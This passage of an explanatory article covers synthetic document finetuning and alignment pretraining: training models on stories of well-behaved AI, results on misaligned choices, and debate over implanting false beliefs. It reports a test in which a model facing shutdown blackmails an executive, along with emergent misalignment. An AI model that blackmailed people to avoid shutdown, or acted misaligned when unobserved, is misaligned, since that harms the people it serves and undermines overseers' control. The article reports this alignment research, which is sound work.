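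Models don't necessarily discount synthetic documents in practice, however. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the apparent credibility of a source had little effect, and a notice that the documents were false weakened belief only in egregious claims. Both results can hold because ignoring the unreliable definitions in the alias experiment helped the model predict other text in the same training data, while nothing in SDF training data rewards the model for doubting the documents.

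### Stories about well-behaved AI

The question matters more now that developers use generated documents to influence how models behave. If a model's training data mostly describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power, the model may learn to act the same way when it takes the role of an AI assistant. The remedy would be to add documents about AI systems that behave well. Several earlier forum posts raised this idea, and *Claude is now alignment pretrained* mentions one proposal to write fiction with AI characters as role models.

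Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary data, and another on ordinary data with most discussion of AI removed. Two more trained on ordinary data plus about 1% generated documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

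In the test, the models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 situations. The researchers had generated documents about situations similar to 2,671 of these, but not to the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before instruction tuning.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
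| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing the existing discussion. The benefit also lasted after the models went through the same instruction tuning and preference training. With a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary model after this training, which does not fit the simple account that models copy what they read.

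Developers do not need to add the documents from the start. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they included them throughout. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

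These results are promising, but they come from one run per condition with small models, and choosing between two described actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Kutasov and colleagues used a more realistic test, in which a model manages email for a fictional company, learns that an executive is about to shut it down, and finds evidence of the executive's affair. SDF on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI reduced how often the model blackmailed the executive from 65% to 19%. The stories were clearly fictional, and most did not resemble the test. Anthropic has used such methods on all its released models since Claude Opus 4.5.

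The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. In the discussion of *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, however, one commenter objects that the researchers tested only reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Training that rewards a model for completing difficult tasks might weaken the effect more. Another commenter disputes the word "pretraining", since the model was trained on the documents after the base model's training had finished.

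Some critics fear that the approach could backfire with more capable models. A model that recognises the documents as fabrications might conclude that its developers tried to deceive it because they did not trust it. In many stories, such as *The Matrix*, a character discovers that the world is an illusion and rebels against its makers. The model might adopt that role and become secretive and distrustful. If the documents were used in pretraining, the character could be especially hard to remove, because their effects last through later training.

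Defenders reply that there is no evidence of this, and cite the finding that a source's credibility made little difference in SDF. They also doubt that a model would resent a good start in pretraining more than later attempts to change its character. A model has little awareness of its situation during pretraining, and by the time it gains more, the documents may already have shaped it. Developers also use synthetic text for many other purposes, so its presence alone would not suggest deception.

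The critics answer that the SDF experiments used about 20 million tokens per claim, while about 11 billion were generated for the pretraining experiments. They add that models already represent egregiously false claims differently from what they learned in ordinary training, and that larger models might represent more of their synthetic documents this way.

The backfire argument is speculative, but developers can easily avoid the deception by labeling the stories as fiction written for training, as some defenders recommend. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that such stories can work even when the model doesn't take them for real events. Developers could instead add more real documents about cooperative AI, but there may not be enough.

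### Should developers train models on falsehoods?

Critics of SDF argue that deliberately misleading a model creates an adversarial relationship and may make the model distressed or paranoid. They also expect implanted beliefs to be fragile, like the slogans that Soviet party members repeated in public without necessarily believing them. Web pages and users' messages already contain lies, but developers choose finetuning data with care. The critics therefore see finetuning as one of the few channels a model has reason to trust, and they consider lying through it worse than failing to remove lies from the web.

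Defenders of SDF point to research that would be hard to do without it, such as studying how a model acts when it believes nobody is watching. Wang and colleagues recommend caution outside research and say that developers who use SDF in a released model should tell the model so, even if they do not reveal which beliefs are false. One defender compares this disclosure to a virology professor warning students on the first day that the course contains some false information to hinder anyone planning to build a weapon. Students could still trust the professor on other subjects. Sutradhar and Roger also describe their method as a research tool, not one for deployed models.

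Disclosure does not reassure the critics, because a model that knows its developers sometimes lie during training may doubt everything it learns there, including what they say about which parts are true. Developers may also need models to believe them one day, for example if they offer a misaligned model a deal in return for admitting what it wants.

Defenders of the method hope to protect models' trust in their developers by confining the lies to research models. They also think it matters that research models run in far fewer copies than released ones. But researchers try to make their tests look like real use, so a released model may suspect, even in real use, that it is being tested and lied to by its developers. One defender concedes this and is unsure how far the distrust would spread. The same defender notes that researchers already tell models many false things in ordinary tests.
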